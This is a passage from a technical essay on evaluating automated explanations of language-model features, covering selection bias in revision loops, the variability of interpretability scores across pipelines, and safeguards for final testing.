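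The final explanation may be the most accurate, or the feature may instead respond to a phrase such as "was cancelled", which the longer description encourages the generator to include. The generated-text score is the same in both cases.

The researchers found some evidence of a trade-off. When they increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, more generated sentences passed, but the explanations described the feature's effect on the subject model's output less well. They concluded that optimising for the highest activation narrows an explanation's meaning. This is only indirect evidence about the second error, because a feature's effect on the output is different from what activates it.

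Repeated testing can produce a pass even if the wording never improves. Suppose the feature fires on 60% of the sentences for every version of an explanation, and a version passes if at least four of five sentences activate it. Each version has a 34% chance of passing. If the agent tries five versions, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes. The version that passes therefore needs a new set of sentences for its final score.

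*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, an agent with a similar problem. To test an explanation of a feature, InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. It scores the explanation on seven measures and revises it up to four times. A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if the original and four revisions were all equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The expected share is lower when the agent stops early, so these figures alone can't show how much revision helped. The seven measures used to rank the explanations had also guided the revisions.

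### FADE's comparison with Transluce

There is partial evidence that tuning explanations for one score can improve that score more than others. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce trained a model to write explanations and released them for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Puri and colleagues report that the model was trained on the explanations with the best simulation scores, which are a version of the 2023 correlation score.

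Puri and colleagues wrote their own explanations for a random sample of these neurons from layer 19. Their explanations scored slightly lower than Transluce's on Clarity, which uses generated text, and considerably higher on Responsiveness and Purity, which use corpus text. Purity measures whether the sentences with the strongest activations express the concept. They attribute the difference to Transluce's tuning for the simulation score, which they consider closer to Clarity than to Responsiveness or Purity.

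This supports testing on both kinds of text, but it doesn't show what happens when researchers tune explanations on generated text, because the simulation score uses existing text. Puri and colleagues had also adjusted their prompts using FADE's results, which may have given their explanations an advantage on FADE's scores. They used text from the Pile both to write their explanations and to test them. Transluce's explanations may describe how the neurons behave on a different kind of text, since an example on its page reads like a request to a chatbot.

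### How much the choice of pipeline changes a score

A revision loop compares explanations by their scores, so it can choose a worse explanation if those scores vary for reasons unrelated to quality. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this variation by changing the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explaining model or the wording of the explanation. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M as intraclass correlations, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. The paper treats values below 0.5 as poor. In detection, a model identifies activating passages, and in fuzzing, it judges marked tokens.

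| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but for every score except fuzzing, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. A low correlation can also occur when the features are all about equally easy to explain, since there are then few stable differences between them.

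All four scores use existing text, so the study doesn't show how much a score would change with another generator or another set of generated sentences. The stability under rewording also may not carry over to tests that use generated text. Swapping a synonym in the explanation leaves existing passages unchanged, but it may lead a generator to write quite different sentences.

The paper recommends repeating an evaluation with several independent draws and reporting how well the scores agree. For a generated-text test, this would mean using several sets of sentences from separate requests, with at least one set from another generator.

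### Safeguards for the final test

The final test should use a generator that was not used to write or revise the explanation. Liu and colleagues took a similar precaution when they had GPT-5.6 Sol rejudge their explanations of what a feature does to the output and how that relates to its input, but they did not use it to repeat the test that depends on generated prompts. The tester should use the new generator to test both the original and the revised explanation. If revision raises the firing rate by 30 points with the old generator but 5 with the new one, most of the gain probably depends on patterns in the old generator's text.

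The tester also needs the two sets of real text from the controlled test, passages that fit the explanation and held-out activating examples, both taken from corpus text that the loop never used. The held-out examples are especially important after revision, which can narrow an explanation while raising its other scores, as in these invented results for the weekday neuron:

| Explanation | Fires on new generated text | Fires on real passages that fit | Held-out activating examples that fit |
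|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Appointments on a weekday | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Phrases such as "on Thursday" and "on Google" | 90% | 85% | 95% |

A tester who saw only the first column would choose the explanation about appointments, but the last column shows that that explanation leaves out four-fifths of the real examples. Reporting both the generated-text and corpus scores, before and after revision, lets readers see whether one improved while the other got worse.

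Only the surviving explanations reach the final test, so these scores can't show whether the agent dropped a correct one earlier. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system logs its prompts and scores. With such a log, a tester can find the explanations that the agent rejected after the neuron didn't activate on the test sentences, and test them on real passages too.
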